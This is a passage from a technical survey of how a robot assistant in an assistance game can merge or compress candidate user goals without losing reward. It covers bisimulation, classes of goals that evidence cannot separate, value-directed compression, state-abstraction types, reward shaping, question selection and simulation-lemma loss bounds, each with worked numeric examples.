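A robot helps with soup in four stages: chopping, simmering, serving and washing up. The two candidate goals, soup in a bowl and soup in a mug, differ in reward only at the serving stage, so Step 1 separates them only there. In the next round, the algorithm splits the simmering stage because it leads to two different blocks, depending on the goal. A round later, it splits the chopping stage for the same reason. It never splits the washing-up stage, since nothing after it depends on bowl or mug.

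The robot must therefore distinguish the two goals while it cooks, but can merge them once it has served the soup. More generally, two goals share a block at state s if they have the same rewards and the same human policy at s and at every state that could follow. A belief can therefore shrink as a task goes on, even if the user gives no further evidence about the goal.

Dean and Givan proved that the algorithm never needs to undo a split. If two states in a block differ in their chance of reaching some other block, no valid partition that respects the starting distinctions puts them together. The algorithm therefore ends with the same blocks whatever order it works in, and no such partition has fewer blocks. The number of splits grows at most linearly with the number of final blocks, and the number of comparisons grows at most quadratically.

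They also showed that splitting the goals into more blocks than necessary still gives an optimal plan, although the extra blocks make planning slower. A designer who cannot tell whether two goals match can therefore keep them separate without losing reward.

Faster versions of the algorithm exist. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) reports a running time proportional to m · log(m + n) for a model with n states and m transitions. After each split, the algorithm uses every new block except the largest to test the others, so each state takes part in only about log n tests. The paper adds a better order of tests and a faster way to look up probabilities, which cut the running time by a factor of about ten on average.

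Mohagheghi and Salehi's software checks whether systems such as security protocols can reach a bad state. For this purpose, they use a definition of bisimulation that ignores the names of actions, so an action available in one state may match a different action in the other. This definition would cause serious errors in an assistant. Suppose a user wants either the left button or the right button pressed and gives no signal of which. Under each goal, one button satisfies the user and the other does not, so a definition that ignores names merges the two goals. In the merged model, the robot can always satisfy its user, although the real robot doesn't know which button to press. A designer who borrows verification software has to make it match each action only with the action of the same name.

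None of this helps if there are too many goals to list. Dean and Givan addressed such problems by describing each block with a logical formula over a set of variables, so the algorithm never has to visit the states one at a time. In one of their examples, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, give eight states. Only A affects the reward, B affects the future of A in some states, and C affects neither. The algorithm starts with two blocks, A and not-A, then splits not-A according to B. The three resulting blocks don't depend on C.

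A designer could treat the features of a goal in the same way. If the user's favourite roof colour affects neither the task's rewards nor anything the user does, the designer can drop it. But finding the smallest set of blocks in this form is NP-hard. A method that needs less computation looks only for whole variables to drop. It may keep distinctions that don't matter, but this is safe by the theorem about extra splits.

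### Goals that evidence cannot separate

Bisimulation keeps goals 3, 4 and 5 apart because their rewards differ. But users with these goals send the same signals, so the robot will never learn which of the three it faces. Suppose θ and θ′ give the same human policy in every state. After the human actions a_1, …, a_t in states s_1, …, s_t, the ratio of their probabilities is

b_t(θ) / b_t(θ′) = [b_0(θ) / b_0(θ′)] · Π_i [π^H(a_i | s_i, θ) / π^H(a_i | s_i, θ′)] = b_0(θ) / b_0(θ′)

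Each factor in the product is 1, so the ratio stays at its prior value. The goals' total probability may rise or fall, but each goal's share of that total stays constant.

Let C be a class of such goals, with total probability b_t(C) at time t. Its contribution to the expected reward of an action is

Σ_{θ∈C} b_t(θ) · R(s, a; θ) = b_t(C) · R̄_C(s, a), where R̄_C(s, a) = Σ_{θ∈C} b_0(θ) · R(s, a; θ) / b_0(C)

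Here a stands for both players' actions, and R̄_C is the average reward function of the class, weighted by the prior. R̄_C never changes, so the robot can replace the class with a single goal that has this reward function and lose nothing. This extends the earlier result on averaging, which covered the case where no further evidence could separate any of the goals. Here the robot may still learn whether the true goal is in C, but not which member of C it is. The result follows from Bayes' rule in a few steps and holds for any assistance game in which the human policy is fixed.

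Under the condition, the five goals in the table form two classes. Goals 1 and 2 keep their rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. Goals 3, 4 and 5 become one goal that has rewards of 1/3 for A and 2 for B. After one x, a robot that tracks all five goals values A at 0.36/0.44, or about 0.82, and B at 0.24/0.44, or about 0.55. A robot that tracks only the two classes gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and gets the same values of 0.73 + 0.27/3 = 0.82 for A and 0.27 × 2 = 0.55 for B (with rounding).

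Merging can go much further and reduce infinitely many goals to two. In the office-supplies game, a human who ignores the robot behaves one way for every θ below one half and another way for every θ above it. The two merged goals have mean θ of 1/4 and 3/4, and the one-bit summary with its boundary at one half is lossless for this human.

If the user always takes the best action, goals with different rewards often lead to exactly the same behaviour, because small changes in the goal leave the best action unchanged. Many models instead assume a noisily rational user, who chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. This user's behaviour shifts with any change in the relative value of their actions, so two goals can't be told apart mainly when they differ over something that the observed actions don't affect. For example, a robot that watches someone cook learns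 nothing about whether they want the garage cleared, so it may as well use the average over both possibilities until it learns more.

Unlike bisimulation classes, these classes depend on the prior. If goal 5 were ten times as likely as goal 3 or goal 4, the merged goal's reward would be 0.83 for A and 0.5 for B, so the best action for the class would switch from B to A. A designer who moves the robot to a new group of users has to recalculate the averages.

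One argument for merging goals by reward alone is that a robot that cares only about reward need not distinguish goals with the same rewards. This would put goals 1, 2 and 5 together and leave three classes. The merged class would need a single chance of sending x, and the obvious choice is the average, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6.

The first update is then correct. But within the class, an x also makes goals 1 and 2 more likely relative to goal 5. The chance of a second x, given the first, is therefore about 0.73, but the merged model keeps it at 0.6. As a result, the model gives two x signals a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, when the correct value is (0.64 + 0.64 + 0.04)/3 = 0.44.

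The error doesn't change what the robot does with up to three signals, but it can with four. Suppose the user sends two x's and two y's. Under every goal in the table, the probability of any particular order of these signals is 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.0256, so they give no evidence about the goal. The true probability of the class is still 0.6, and B is the better choice, worth 1.2 to A's 0.6. The merged model raises the probability to 0.77, so the robot chooses A. Two x's and two y's occur about 15% of the time, so the robot loses 0.09 on average out of a possible 1.50.

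The mistake is easy to make because the robot's model correctly predicts each signal taken individually. A test that compared its predictions with only one signal per user would not reveal it.

### Keeping weighted sums instead of classes

Sorting goals into classes is only one way to shorten a belief. A robot could also keep a few weighted sums of the probabilities, without assigning each goal to a class. Poupart and Boutilier (2002), in *Value-Directed Compression of POMDPs*, worked out when such sums are enough. Write the belief b as a row of numbers, one for each hidden state, and let F be a matrix with one column for each sum that the robot keeps. The summary is the product bF. It is lossless if there are smaller arrays R̃ and T̃ such that

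R = F R̃

T^{a,z} F = F T̃^{a,z} for every action a and observation z

R lists the rewards of the hidden states. T^{a,z} is the matrix that updates the belief after action a and observation z, without the final rescaling. The first equation lets the robot calculate its expected reward from the summary, and the second lets it calculate the next summary from the current one alone. Poupart and Boutilier proved that if both equations hold, every policy has the same value in the compressed problem as in the original. Their result for POMDPs also applies to an assistance game with a fixed human policy, because that game is a POMDP.

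Their algorithm for finding F multiplies the reward vector by every T^{a,z} and keeps each product that is not a linear combination of the vectors it already has. It repeats this with the new vectors until no more are added. The result is the smallest set of sums that satisfies both equations.

In the five-goal table, there is one reward vector for each robot action, and an update multiplies each entry by the chance of the signal under that goal:

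- The vector for A is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying by the chance of x gives (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2), which is new, so the algorithm keeps it.
- Multiplying by the chance of x again gives (0.64, 0.64, 0, 0, 0.04). This equals the previous vector minus 0.16 times the first, so it adds nothing.
- The vector for B is (0, 0, 4, 2, 0). Multiplying by the chance of x gives 0.2 times the same vector, which adds nothing either.

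Signal y also adds nothing, because each of its products is the original vector minus the product for x. The robot therefore needs three numbers, where bisimulation needed four, because it can replace the separate probabilities of goals 3 and 4 with 4b(3) + 2b(4), their combined contribution to the value of B.

Any bisimulation fits this scheme, with a column of ones and zeros for each class. Poupart and Boutilier present their method as a generalisation of the one by Givan and colleagues. The two-class summary compresses more than Poupart and Boutilier's algorithm does because it uses the prior. The algorithm searches for sums that work from any starting belief. If the robot always starts with five equal probabilities, many beliefs can never arise, such as one that favours goal 3 over goal 4, so two sums are enough.

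The method can also find summaries that hold more than the mean but less than the whole belief. If the robot in the office-supplies game will see no more of the user's behaviour, the updates change nothing, the algorithm stops at the reward vectors, and the summary amounts to the mean of θ. If the user will instead make k more items before the robot acts, each a paperclip with probability θ and a staple otherwise, the robot needs more. Each item multiplies the vectors by θ or by 1 − θ, which raises the highest power of θ by one, so the robot needs the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ^(k+1). With one item to come, the mean and the mean square are enough. A robot that expects a long series of clues may need nearly the whole belief, and its summary can shrink as fewer clues remain.

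It is hard to predict how much compression to expect in practice. Poupart and Boutilier tested their method on a small, 32-state planning problem about fetching coffee and reduced the belief to 7 numbers without loss. They also pointed out that a problem with randomly chosen rewards and transition probabilities has essentially no chance of lossless linear compression. A problem can be compressed this way only if it has structure, such as a variable that affects nothing else.

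A model of human policies fitted to data will also hardly ever give two goals exactly the same probabilities, even if the real users behave identically. This is one reason to measure how far two states are from being bisimilar, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) does for states in different MDPs. The exact conditions are also stricter than a robot needs. They preserve the value of every policy, including bad ones that no robot would follow, so they can keep two goals separate even when both have the same best policy.

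### What has to stay the same

Each of these mergers is lossless only for a robot that maximises expected reward. In the class of goals 3, 4 and 5, B is worth 2 on average but gives a user with goal 5 nothing. A designer who wanted to guarantee every user a minimum reward could not see this from the merged goal. Bisimulation is more robust to this problem if the merged goals agree on the reward of every outcome and not just on the average. Similarly, Castro and colleagues compare whole distributions of rewards because the variance of the reward may matter as well as its mean.

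The robot must also have no new source of evidence about the goal. Suppose it knows that the goal is 3, 4 or 5 and will act twice. Using only the merged goal, it chooses B both times and earns an average of 4. If it could see how pleased the user was after the first action, it would learn the reward, infer the goal from it, and switch to A for a user with goal 5, earning an average of 4.33. The merged model cannot represent this discovery because it treats the reward for B as always 2.

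Goals 1 and 2 could still be merged after that particular change, since they have the same rewards. The merge might fail if the assistant also saw answers to a questionnaire that users with goal 1 tend to answer differently from users with goal 2. Knowing which of the two goals is true would be useless in itself, but several answers together would cause the same problem that signals caused for the class of goals 1, 2 and 5, because using a single average chance for each answer gives the wrong total probability for the merged pair after the second answer.

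The assumed human policy must also be correct, and small errors in it build up. If users with goal 5 send x with probability 0.3 instead of the assumed 0.2, each x should multiply the odds of goal 5 over goal 4 by 1.5. After five x's, goal 5 should be 7.6 times as likely as goal 4, but the merged model still assigns them equal probability.

A user who adapts to the robot can make a correct model out of date. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect users to act differently than they would alone, to convey more about what they want. In the office-supplies game, the two classes meet at θ = 1/2. Once users begin to teach, those with θ in a band around that point make one of each item. The old model gives this action a probability of zero for every θ except exactly 1/2, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. The designer cannot repair the model by giving each class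 a new probability of making one of each, because the teaching band covers the top of one class and the bottom of the other. The robot needs a separate class for the band.

Merging loses little in that game, where the teaching raises the robot's reward by less than 0.3. In other games it can lose nearly all the reward. Suppose there are n equally likely goals, a different robot action satisfies each one, and the user's own work looks the same for all of them. No evidence separates the goals, so they all merge into one, and the robot satisfies the user with probability 1/n. If the user has n gestures available and both players agree on what they mean, the robot can satisfy the user every time. But a robot that plans with the single merged goal will act the same way whatever the gesture. A user who notices this has no reason to keep gesturing, so a designer who later checks the records will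 find that users with different goals behave alike, as the merge assumed.

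## Is it enough to remember which action is best for each goal?

Remembering only the best action for each goal is enough once the robot knows the goal, but it may not be enough while the robot is unsure. The robot may then have to choose between an action that suits one goal and an action that suits another, and for that it needs to know how much better or worse each action is under each goal. A designer who merges any two goals with the same best policy goes further than the exact conditions allow and discards this information.

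### Five ways to merge states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the known ways of merging an MDP's states into five types, by what the merged states must have in common. The table gives the paper's results for planning and for Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience instead of calculating it from a model.

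| What merged states share | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chance of reaching each class (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
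| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Each condition implies the ones below it, as Abel (2020) sets out formally in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Conditions lower in the table therefore allow larger classes and a smaller model.

Walsh, Li and Littman compare the last three types in a small grid in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the counter for a penalty of 1, or raise the colour for a penalty that grows with the current colour, but neither helps it reach the exit. The agent must keep the colour to preserve the value of every action, because the colour affects the penalty for raising it. X and Y are enough to preserve the best action and its value. X alone is enough to preserve the best action, but planning with only X produces a policy that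 is not optimal in the full grid.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) explains this kind of failure with a four-state example. In a simplified version, a robot chooses between two doors. Door 1 earns nothing and leads to a room where pressing a button earns 3. Door 2 earns 1 and leads to a room where pressing a button earns 1. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so a rule that looks only at best actions merges them. Without discounting, the robot should take Door 1, for a total of 3 instead of 2. But in the merged model both doors lead to the same room, so Door 2 looks better by the 1 it earns immediately.

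The merged states can still express the best policy, which is to take Door 1 and press the button, but planning with the merged model does not find it. Abel lists the loss of this type of abstraction as zero, which is right for the best policy the merged states can express but not for the policy a planner computes from the merged model.

Jong and Stone's remedy is to use the merged states only inside temporary courses of action, which the agent can learn to avoid if they turn out badly. They tested it on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and drive to one of four places. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, and their statistical test detected this from 25 runs of Q-learning. The destination is a kind of goal, but the taxi can see it from the start.

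### When the goal is hidden

To apply the five types to goals, say that two goals can merge if they meet the condition in every state of the world. For a robot working alone, the first three types then become the same. Rearranging the definition of Q* gives

R(s, a; θ) = Q*(s, a; θ) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′; θ)

so two goals with the same optimal action values everywhere must also have the same rewards. That leaves two weaker conditions, which are that the goals share the best action and its value, or only the best action.

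The first of these is safe for planning with visible states but not with hidden goals. Suppose a robot can keep or shred a pile of old papers, and the user might have one of three goals:

| Goal | Keep | Shred |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers to keep them | 1 | 0.9 |
| Needs them | 1 | −100 |
| Wants a clear desk | 0 | 1 |

The first two goals have the same best action with the same value. If the robot gives the first and third goals equal probability, shredding is worth 0.95 and keeping 0.5, so it should shred. If it gives the second and third equal probability, shredding is worth −49.5, so it should keep the papers. An agent that knows the goal never needs the value of shredding papers that the user wants to keep, but an agent that is unsure does, because it might shred them by mistake.

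The office-supplies game has the same problem. Users with θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.0 both want 90 paperclips. The table gives the value of each batch to these users and to a user who wants only staples, as well as its average value when the robot considers two of these users equally likely.

| | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6 | 36 | 50 | 54 |
| θ = 1.0 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
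| θ = 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Evenly split between 0.6 and 0 | 63 | 50 | 27 |
| Evenly split between 1.0 and 0 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

In the first mixture the robot should make staples, and in the second it should make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. The user with θ = 0.6 gains only 18 from getting paperclips instead of staples, while the user with θ = 1.0 gains 90.

In general, if the robot will learn nothing more, it should prefer action a to action a′ when

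Σ_θ b(θ) · [R(a; θ) − R(a′; θ)] > 0

A robot that remembers only which action is better under each goal loses the information about how much better it is. It could still choose the action most likely to be best. But if it gives θ = 0.6 a probability of 60% and θ = 0 the other 40%, this rule chooses paperclips, worth 32.4 on average, when staples would be worth 57.6. Paperclips become the best choice only when the probability of θ = 0.6 exceeds about 93%. If the paperclip user has θ = 1.0 instead, a probability of 56% is enough.

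Users with θ = 0.6 and θ = 1.0 both start by making two paperclips, whether or not they are trying to teach the robot, so this evidence can't separate them. The robot can therefore merge them into the class "wants paperclips" without loss if it stores their average reward, weighted by the prior. The loss comes from storing only the class label instead of that average.

Remembering only the best action for each goal is enough in two cases. In the first, every goal that remains possible has the same best policy π*. Then V^π*(s; θ) ≥ V^π(s; θ) for each of those goals and any other policy π, so π* is also best on average, whatever the probabilities. In the second, the robot makes a single decision, and every goal gives a reward of 1 for its own best action and 0 for the rest. The expected reward of an action is then the total probability of the goals for which it is best. If more evidence is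 to come in this second case, goals merged because they share a best action must also share a human policy, so that the robot can update their total probability correctly.

### Changing the rewards but not the best policy

Many reward functions have the same best policy, so a designer can write each candidate goal in several ways. When the robot is unsure of the goal, some but not all of these choices change what it does.

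*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies two changes to a single reward function that always preserve the best policy. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number and adds a constant. The second, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Designers use it to reward an agent for progress before it finishes a task. The paper also proves that any other change can make the agent choose a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

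Suppose a designer gives the state "vegetables chopped" a potential of 10 under the soup goal and every other state a potential of zero. The robot gains 10γ when it enters this state and loses 10 when it leaves at the next step. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the robot gains nothing from the chopping itself.

Potential shaping remains harmless when the goal is uncertain, even if each goal θ has its own potential Φ_θ. Along any sequence of states s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the added rewards are

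Σ_t γ^t · [γΦ_θ(s_{t+1}) − Φ_θ(s_t)] = −Φ_θ(s_0)

because each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. (This assumes that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The value of any policy π under goal θ therefore changes from V^π(s_0; θ) to V^π(s_0; θ) − Φ_θ(s_0). Averaging over the belief gives

Σ_θ b(θ) · V^π(s_0; θ) − Σ_θ b(θ) · Φ_θ(s_0)

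The second sum is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. The argument does not depend on how π picks its actions, so it covers a robot that asks questions and learns from the answers, as long as the user behaves as before. It also covers any pair of policies for the two players in an assistance game.

Rescaling the rewards of only one goal, however, can change the robot's choice. If the designer multiplies them by a positive constant c, that goal contributes c · b(θ) · V^π(s; θ) to the average, which has the same effect as making the goal c times as probable relative to the others. Multiplying the rewards of every goal by the same c does not change the choice.

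A designer can easily do this by accident, for example by rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1 so that they look comparable. For θ = 0.6, the three batches are worth 36, 50 and 54, which become 0, 0.78 and 1. For θ = 0, they are worth 90, 50 and 0, which become 1, 0.56 and 0. Each user's best batch is unchanged. But with an even split between the two, the mixed batch now averages 0.67 and each of the others 0.5, so the robot makes the mixed batch and earns 50 on the original scale, when it could have earned 63. This happens because the rescaling gives the θ = 0.6 user, who is nearly indifferent between the batches, five times as much weight relative to the other user.

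Rescaling also preserves each goal's ranking of all policies, so even a complete ranking for every goal would not be enough for the robot to decide what to do when it is unsure which goal is right.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. Besides shaping and rescaling the reward, the designer may lower, by any amount, the reward of an action that is never best. The first two goals in the shredding example differ in just this way, so this change, too, is safe only when the robot knows the goal.

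The paper also covers how much a learner could find out about a user's reward function from unlimited data. If the user always acts optimally, the data fit every reward function with the same optimal policies, so the learner cannot infer the stakes. If the user is noisily rational, the learner can find out much more, recovering the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. By the argument above, neither kind of remaining uncertainty affects the robot's choice.

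The user's mistakes give the robot extra information about the goal. In the office-supplies game, two paperclips are worth 2θ to the user and two staples 2(1 − θ). With a standard amount of noise, a user with θ = 0.6 is about 1.5 times as likely to make two paperclips as two staples, and a user with θ = 1.0 about 7.4 times as likely. A robot that merges these goals because they have the same best action cannot learn from this difference. To learn from it, a robot also needs to know how noisy the user is, because someone with twice the stakes and proportionally more noise would behave in the same way.

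### Asking only about what affects the decision

The best argument for merging goals by their best action is that it can spare the user many questions. If there are 1,000 equally likely goals but only three possible actions, finding the exact goal takes about ten yes-or-no answers, while finding the best action takes at most two. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) apply this principle in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*. They group hypotheses into overlapping regions, one for each decision, and choose tests to try to narrow the uncertainty to a single region as quickly as possible.

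Suppose an agent may ask one question with k possible answers before it makes a decision. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) proved, in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, that no such question has a higher value of information than the best question of the form "Which of these k decisions do you prefer?"

The proof starts with an arbitrary question. Let P(j | θ) be the probability that a user with goal θ gives answer j, and let u_j be the decision that the agent would then make. The expected reward is at most

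Σ_θ b(θ) · Σ_j P(j | θ) · R(u_j; θ) ≤ Σ_θ b(θ) · max_j R(u_j; θ)

because an average over the decisions u_j cannot exceed the best of them. The right-hand side is what the agent would earn by asking the user which of u_1, …, u_k is best and then doing as told. So the agent can replace any question with one about the decisions it would lead to, and lose nothing. The theorem covers any finite decision problem with a user who answers correctly, and it applies directly to a robot that asks one question and then acts alone.

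In the office-supplies game with all values of θ equally likely, suppose the robot asks, "Would you prefer 50 of each or 90 paperclips?" Users with θ below 5/9 choose the mixed batch. To these users, 90 staples are worth 65 on average and the mixed batch 50, so the robot should make staples when it hears "50 of each". It earns 67.2 overall. Following the proof, the robot can do better by asking about the two batches it would actually make, 90 staples and 90 paperclips. The answer shows whether θ is above or below one half, which is the one-bit summary that earns 67.5. The user only names a preferred batch, but the robot needs to know how much each batch is worth at each θ, both to choose the question and to act on the answer.

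Asking the user to choose among all three batches would add less than 0.3, which may not justify a longer question. A robot that had to find the best action for every user would still ask it, because a rule based only on best actions doesn't distinguish a trivial mistake from a disastrous one.

The result changes if the agent can ask several questions. Suppose there are four decisions, the user could rank them in any order, and the agent has two yes-or-no questions. If it first asks whether the user prefers decision 1 or 2 and hears "1", then decisions 1, 3 and 4 could all still be best, and one more comparison of two decisions can't settle which. The agent should instead first ask whether the best decision is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and then ask which of the two decisions in that set the user prefers. Cohn and colleagues proved that questions about sets of decisions are always enough, however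 many questions the agent may ask.

Finding a valuable question can take a lot of computation, because the agent must work out what it would do after each possible answer. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, measured how long this takes in a driving simulation with about 1,000 possible reward functions. The agent could ask what the user would do in a given traffic situation. Assessing a question by how unsure the agent was of the answer was about 200 times faster than calculating the value of information. The slower method chose better questions only if it had at least three seconds. Using the fast method to make a shortlist and the slow one to choose from it matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

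*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) tests how much of a reward function an agent can leave unknown. The agent keeps an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state and action, but no probabilities. It chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a policy could lose relative to the optimal one under any reward function within the bounds. It then asks questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?" It prefers to ask about rewards that have wide bounds and belong to states and actions that occur often, either under its own policy or under the policy that could outperform it by the most.

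In 20 randomly generated MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent reduced its maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 answers on average, even though its bounds on the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler rule, which always halved the widest gap between bounds, cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

In a larger test, the agent divided computing resources between two servers, a task with 900 pairs of states and actions. Its regret was close to zero after 200 questions, and it asked about only 12% of the pairs. An agent that instead maximised its worst-case reward asked about 68% of them and ended with higher regret. Simulated users who made no mistakes answered the questions in both tests, so real users might need to answer more.

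When the maximum regret is zero, one policy is optimal for every reward function that remains possible. The robot can then discard the bounds and keep only the policy, as long as the available actions stay the same. Until then it needs the bounds, because it uses the size of the possible loss to choose its next question and decide when to stop asking.

Coarser classes can also reduce the data a system needs for learning. *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) merges the possible outcomes of a prediction in the way that loses the least information relevant to a decision. The method measures this loss using the utilities of the decisions, so the merging depends on the stakes. A model that predicts the merged outcomes needs much less data, and this led to better decisions overall in tests that included managing a wildfire.

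Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, applied the idea to learning from comparisons. The usual method picks the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reveal the most about the parameters of the reward function. It may spend questions on parameters that hardly affect behaviour. Ellis and colleagues instead choose the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from the belief should agree best, by a measure that the designer picks. They tried three:

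- Log-likelihood measures whether the two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons.
- The ρ-projection measures whether they rank behaviours in the same order, with similar strengths of preference.
- EPIC distance compares reward functions after removing differences due to potential shaping and positive rescaling.

They tested these measures in three settings, each with simulated users and a change of domain between learning and use. In the first, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features whose distribution changed. In the second, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the learned reward. In the third, the system learned preferences about writing from a forum on veterinary questions and applied them to a forum on philosophy. The new method beat the usual one in all three settings, by up to 85%. But choosing questions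 by a measure did not always give the best score on that measure. In the writing task, choosing by log-likelihood eventually gave better ρ-projection scores than choosing by the ρ-projection itself.

These experiments do not isolate the benefit of ignoring differences that leave behaviour unchanged. The new method could use examples from the domain where the reward would be applied, while the usual method ignored that domain, so some of the gain probably came from the extra information. The scores also measure how closely the learned reward matches the true one, not how much reward a robot earned by acting on it.

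The choice of measure also determines whether the robot learns how much a mistake would matter. EPIC distance treats reward functions that differ only in scale as identical, so it assigns no value to a question that reveals only how strongly the user feels. This does no harm if the robot can keep asking until the remaining goals all have the same best policy. If it has to act sooner, it may know that the user wants either paperclips or staples but not which mistake would be worse.

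## How much can an approximate merger cost?

Candidate goals rarely match exactly, so a designer who merges similar ones needs to know how much reward the assistant could lose. The usual answer is an upper bound on this loss, calculated from the largest difference between the merged goals.

Most such bounds come from work on MDPs and POMDPs. Like Poupart and Boutilier's result, they also apply to an assistance game with a fixed human policy.

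### A bound from two kinds of error

Suppose a designer replaces each class of goals with one merged goal, which has its own reward function and human policy. The bound needs three numbers:

- ε is the largest difference between a goal's reward and its merged goal's reward, over all states and pairs of actions.
- η is the largest difference between their human policies in any state, measured in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.
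- D is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards in the game.

Take any robot policy and run it twice, once with a user who has goal θ and once with a user who has the merged goal. We can pair the two users' random choices so that they differ with probability at most η at each step. By step t, counting from zero, each user has acted t + 1 times, so the two runs have parted with probability at most (t + 1)η. Until they part, their rewards differ by at most ε at each step. After that, only D limits the difference. The policy's value therefore differs between the two runs by at most

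Σ_t γ^t · [ε + (t + 1)ηD] = ε/(1 − γ) + ηD/(1 − γ)²

The planner picks the policy that looks best in the merged game. The merged game may overrate that policy by this amount and underrate the truly best policy by the same amount, so

loss ≤ 2[ε/(1 − γ) + ηD/(1 − γ)²]

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model of an MDP. The argument holds for policies that depend on the whole history, so it covers a robot that uses the merged human policies to update its belief. The bound needs no extra term for errors in those updates.

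With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a robot's total discounted reward is at most 10. If ε = 0.01 and η = 0, the bound on lost reward is 0.2. If η is also 0.01, the bound rises to 2.2. Errors about behaviour add more to the bound because an unexpected action by the user can change everything that follows, while an error in the reward counts only once at each step.

A small error about the user's behaviour can cause a loss this large. Suppose a robot must choose once between working beside the user, which earns 1 per step, and working alone, which earns 0.99. At each step, the user has a 1% chance of permanently spoiling the shared work, after which it earns nothing. A designer who rounds this chance to zero values the shared work at 10 and the solitary work at 9.9, so the robot works beside the user. It earns 9.08 on average, which is 0.82 less than it would have earned alone. The bound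 on the loss in this case is 2.

The bound counts some partings twice, because two runs that have already parted cannot part again. The exact limit on the probability that they have parted by step t is 1 − (1 − η)^(t+1), which changes the second term to

ηD / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − η))]

At γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this lowers the term only from 1 to 0.92. At γ = 0.99, the term falls from 100, the most the robot could earn in total, to about 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also criticises the original lemma's bound for becoming vacuous at the large discount factors common in practice, and proves the tightest possible version.

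### Distances between goals

The same question has a longer history for the states of an MDP. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved bounds for four ways of merging similar states when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If their rewards and transition probabilities are within ε, it is at most

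2ε · [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³

The number of states appears in the second bound because small errors in the chance of reaching each state can add up over all of them. Abel and colleagues point out that a bound is uninformative once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can earn. At γ = 0.9, the first bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05, and the second, with 100 states, only if ε is below about 0.00006.

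The other two methods merge states whose optimal values would give each action similar probabilities, for instance under the rule that describes a noisily rational user. They also need an assumption about the overall size of the values, because two actions worth 1 and 2 get the same probabilities under that rule as two actions worth 8 and 9.

These theorems assume that the agent sees its state, so they do not apply directly to a hidden goal, but the first has a simple counterpart. If two goals have optimal action values within ε everywhere, their rewards differ by at most (1 + γ)ε, because each reward equals an action value minus γ times the expected best value at the next step. If users with the two goals also behave alike, the basic bound gives a loss of at most 2(1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 38ε, compared with 200ε for merged states. The bound is smaller here because the robot confuses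 only the goals and still sees the state of the world.

A single ε for transition probabilities ignores where the transitions lead. Ending up with a blue bowl instead of a white one may not matter, while ending up with a broken one does. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, took this into account by turning bisimulation into a distance. In its usual form, the distance between states s and s′ is

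d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W_d(T(· | s, a), T(· | s′, a)) ]

W_d is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions over next states. It is the smallest total obtained by moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, where each move from u to v adds the amount moved times d(u, v). The definition of d is recursive, but applying it repeatedly from d = 0 converges to d. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

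Tao and colleagues extended the distance to states of different MDPs, so a designer can treat each candidate goal as its own MDP. This is the MDP the robot would face if it knew the goal, and its transition probabilities include the user's habits. The new distance obeys a triangle inequality, so two goals that are each close to a third are close to each other. A designer with 1,000 goals in one class can therefore compare 999 of them with one representative instead of comparing all 499,500 pairs. If a robot follows the best policy for one MDP while in another, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matching states.

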